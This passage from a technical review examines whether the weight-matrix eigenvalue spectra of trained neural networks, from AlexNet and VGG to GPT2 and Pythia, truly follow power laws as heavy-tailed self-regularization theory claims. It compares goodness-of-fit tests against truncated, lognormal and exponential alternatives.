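| VGG19, third | 1,000 | 2.07 | 0.06 | Yes | Rejected |

Six of the eight exponents are between 2.07 and 2.29, but the test rejected a power law in five of those six layers. The sixth has only 300 eigenvalues, so the test had little chance of detecting a departure from a power law. The test rejected a power law in all four layers with 4,096 eigenvalues.

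The three exponents for AlexNet are identical to the ones Martin and Mahoney published, but the two groups interpret them differently. Thamm and colleagues conclude that the tails are heavy but that a power law does not generally describe them. They treat the exponent as a heuristic for comparing spectra, not as a property of the tail.

A rejection does not show how far a tail is from a power law. With 1,000 eigenvalues in the tail, the test can reject over a gap of three or four percentage points between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. The weakness that Corral and colleagues describe may also have contributed to the rejections, but the Hill plots, which do not rely on a chosen cut-off, support the same conclusion.

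### Truncated power laws

The HT-SR literature allows for an upper limit to the power law. From the start, Martin and Mahoney described the spectra of large networks as heavy-tailed "but with finite support", meaning that the eigenvalues have a maximum. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, which Mahoney co-wrote, calls the final phase of training a "(possibly truncated) power law". Martin and Hinrichs still write that a power law is a good fit to the spectra of well-trained layers, but in an appendix to their theory they work through a truncated power law with α = 2.

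Any finite matrix has a cut-off, but in a critical magnet the cut-off increases with the size of the magnet. If the cut-off in trained layers increased with layer width in the same way, it would be compatible with a tail that has no characteristic scale, whereas a cut-off that didn't change with width would itself be a characteristic scale.

Truncation also explains only some of the failures. Thamm and colleagues rejected the power law in six layers, and the truncated version fit significantly better in two of them. In the four largest layers, adding a cut-off did not significantly improve the fit, although the second layer of VGG19 came close (p = 0.055). The power law may fail there because the slope changes within the tail, before any cut-off matters.

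*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* replaces the pure power law with the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur family, and shows curves from this family that fit the spectra of a small AlexNet well in all five ordinary phases of training. The family's tails eventually fall exponentially, so a good fit supports a heavy tail over some range but not a power law that continues indefinitely. An exponent fitted to such a spectrum depends on which part of the curve the analyst includes.

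### Tests on language models

Much of the recent work on language models measures how heavy the tail is without establishing its shape. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) reports that 96% of the 168 matrices tested in a small Qwen model, and all 24 in Pythia-70M, had a lower Hill exponent than their shuffled copies. This extends the shuffling result for VGG16 to language models. But the Hill estimator gives a lower exponent for any heavier tail, so the comparison does not distinguish a power law from a lognormal.

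In *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained three small transformers to translate English into Chinese and examined the attention matrices. They found a pronounced heavy tail throughout training in the first layer's value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on. They compared the power law with only one alternative, an exponential. A better fit than an exponential shows only that the tail is heavy, because a lognormal could also fit better than an exponential. Their main aim was to find a signal for when to stop training, and they used the closeness of the power-law fit as that signal.

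In a broader comparison, Mason-Williams and colleagues fitted a power law and four alternatives to every layer of GPT2, GPT2-Large and Pythia-1B, and used likelihood-ratio tests at the 5% level to see which fitted better. The table combines their counts for the three models, which have 258 layers in total.

| Alternative | Power law better | Alternative better | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 26 | 3 | 229 |
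| Lognormal | 0 | 3 | 255 |
| Stretched exponential | 2 | 6 | 250 |
| Truncated power law | 0 | 27 | 231 |

The power law never beat the lognormal or the truncated power law. The lognormal beat the power law in only three of 258 tests. If the two curves fitted equally well, chance alone would produce about 13 significant results, so these three are no evidence for a lognormal. The truncated power law beat the power law 27 times, which is better evidence for truncation, at least in those layers.

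In 229 layers, the test could not separate a power law from an exponential, which has no heavy tail. This reflects the amount of data more than the shape of the spectrum. The average exponent was 3.9 in GPT2 and 4.0 in GPT2-Large, both above 3.5, where maximum likelihood becomes less reliable. At α = 4, even if the tail included all 1,280 eigenvalues of a typical GPT2-Large matrix, the largest would be only about 11 times the smallest.

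These counts are weak evidence about exponents near two. Mason-Williams and colleagues do not break the results down by exponent, and the errors they report imply that α has a standard deviation of about one across the layers of each GPT2 model, so values near two should be rare. Thamm and colleagues' finding that one in six survived is more direct evidence about such values, though it comes from image classifiers.

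The averages also fit poorly with the strongest version of HT-SR, which Hadfield summarizes as saying that α = 2 is ideal whatever the data, architecture or training procedure. Neither GPT2 model has an average α close to 2, although both averages are within the range of 2 to 6. The average can also vary with the training procedure. *HTMuon* reports that two small LLaMA models had a higher average α when trained with the Muon algorithm than with its variant COSMOS.

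The same tests gave clearer results for image models. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that a lognormal fit significantly better than a power law in 10 of 37 layers of a ResNet and 7 of 50 layers of a vision transformer, and the power law never fit better.

Their clearest results came from a test with far more eigenvalues. They trained 100 copies of a small network on handwritten digits and pooled each layer's eigenvalues across the copies, which gave 51,200 for every layer but the last. The power law fit better than an exponential in five of the six layers, so most of the tails were heavy. But in all six, the lognormal, the stretched exponential and the truncated power law fit clearly better than the power law. Pooling could contribute, since a mixture of power laws with different cut-offs is not itself a power law. However, the copies had the same architecture, training data and initialization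 method, so their spectra should have been similar. The individual networks had average exponents between 3.8 and 4.8, and nobody appears to have run an equally large test on layers with exponents near two.
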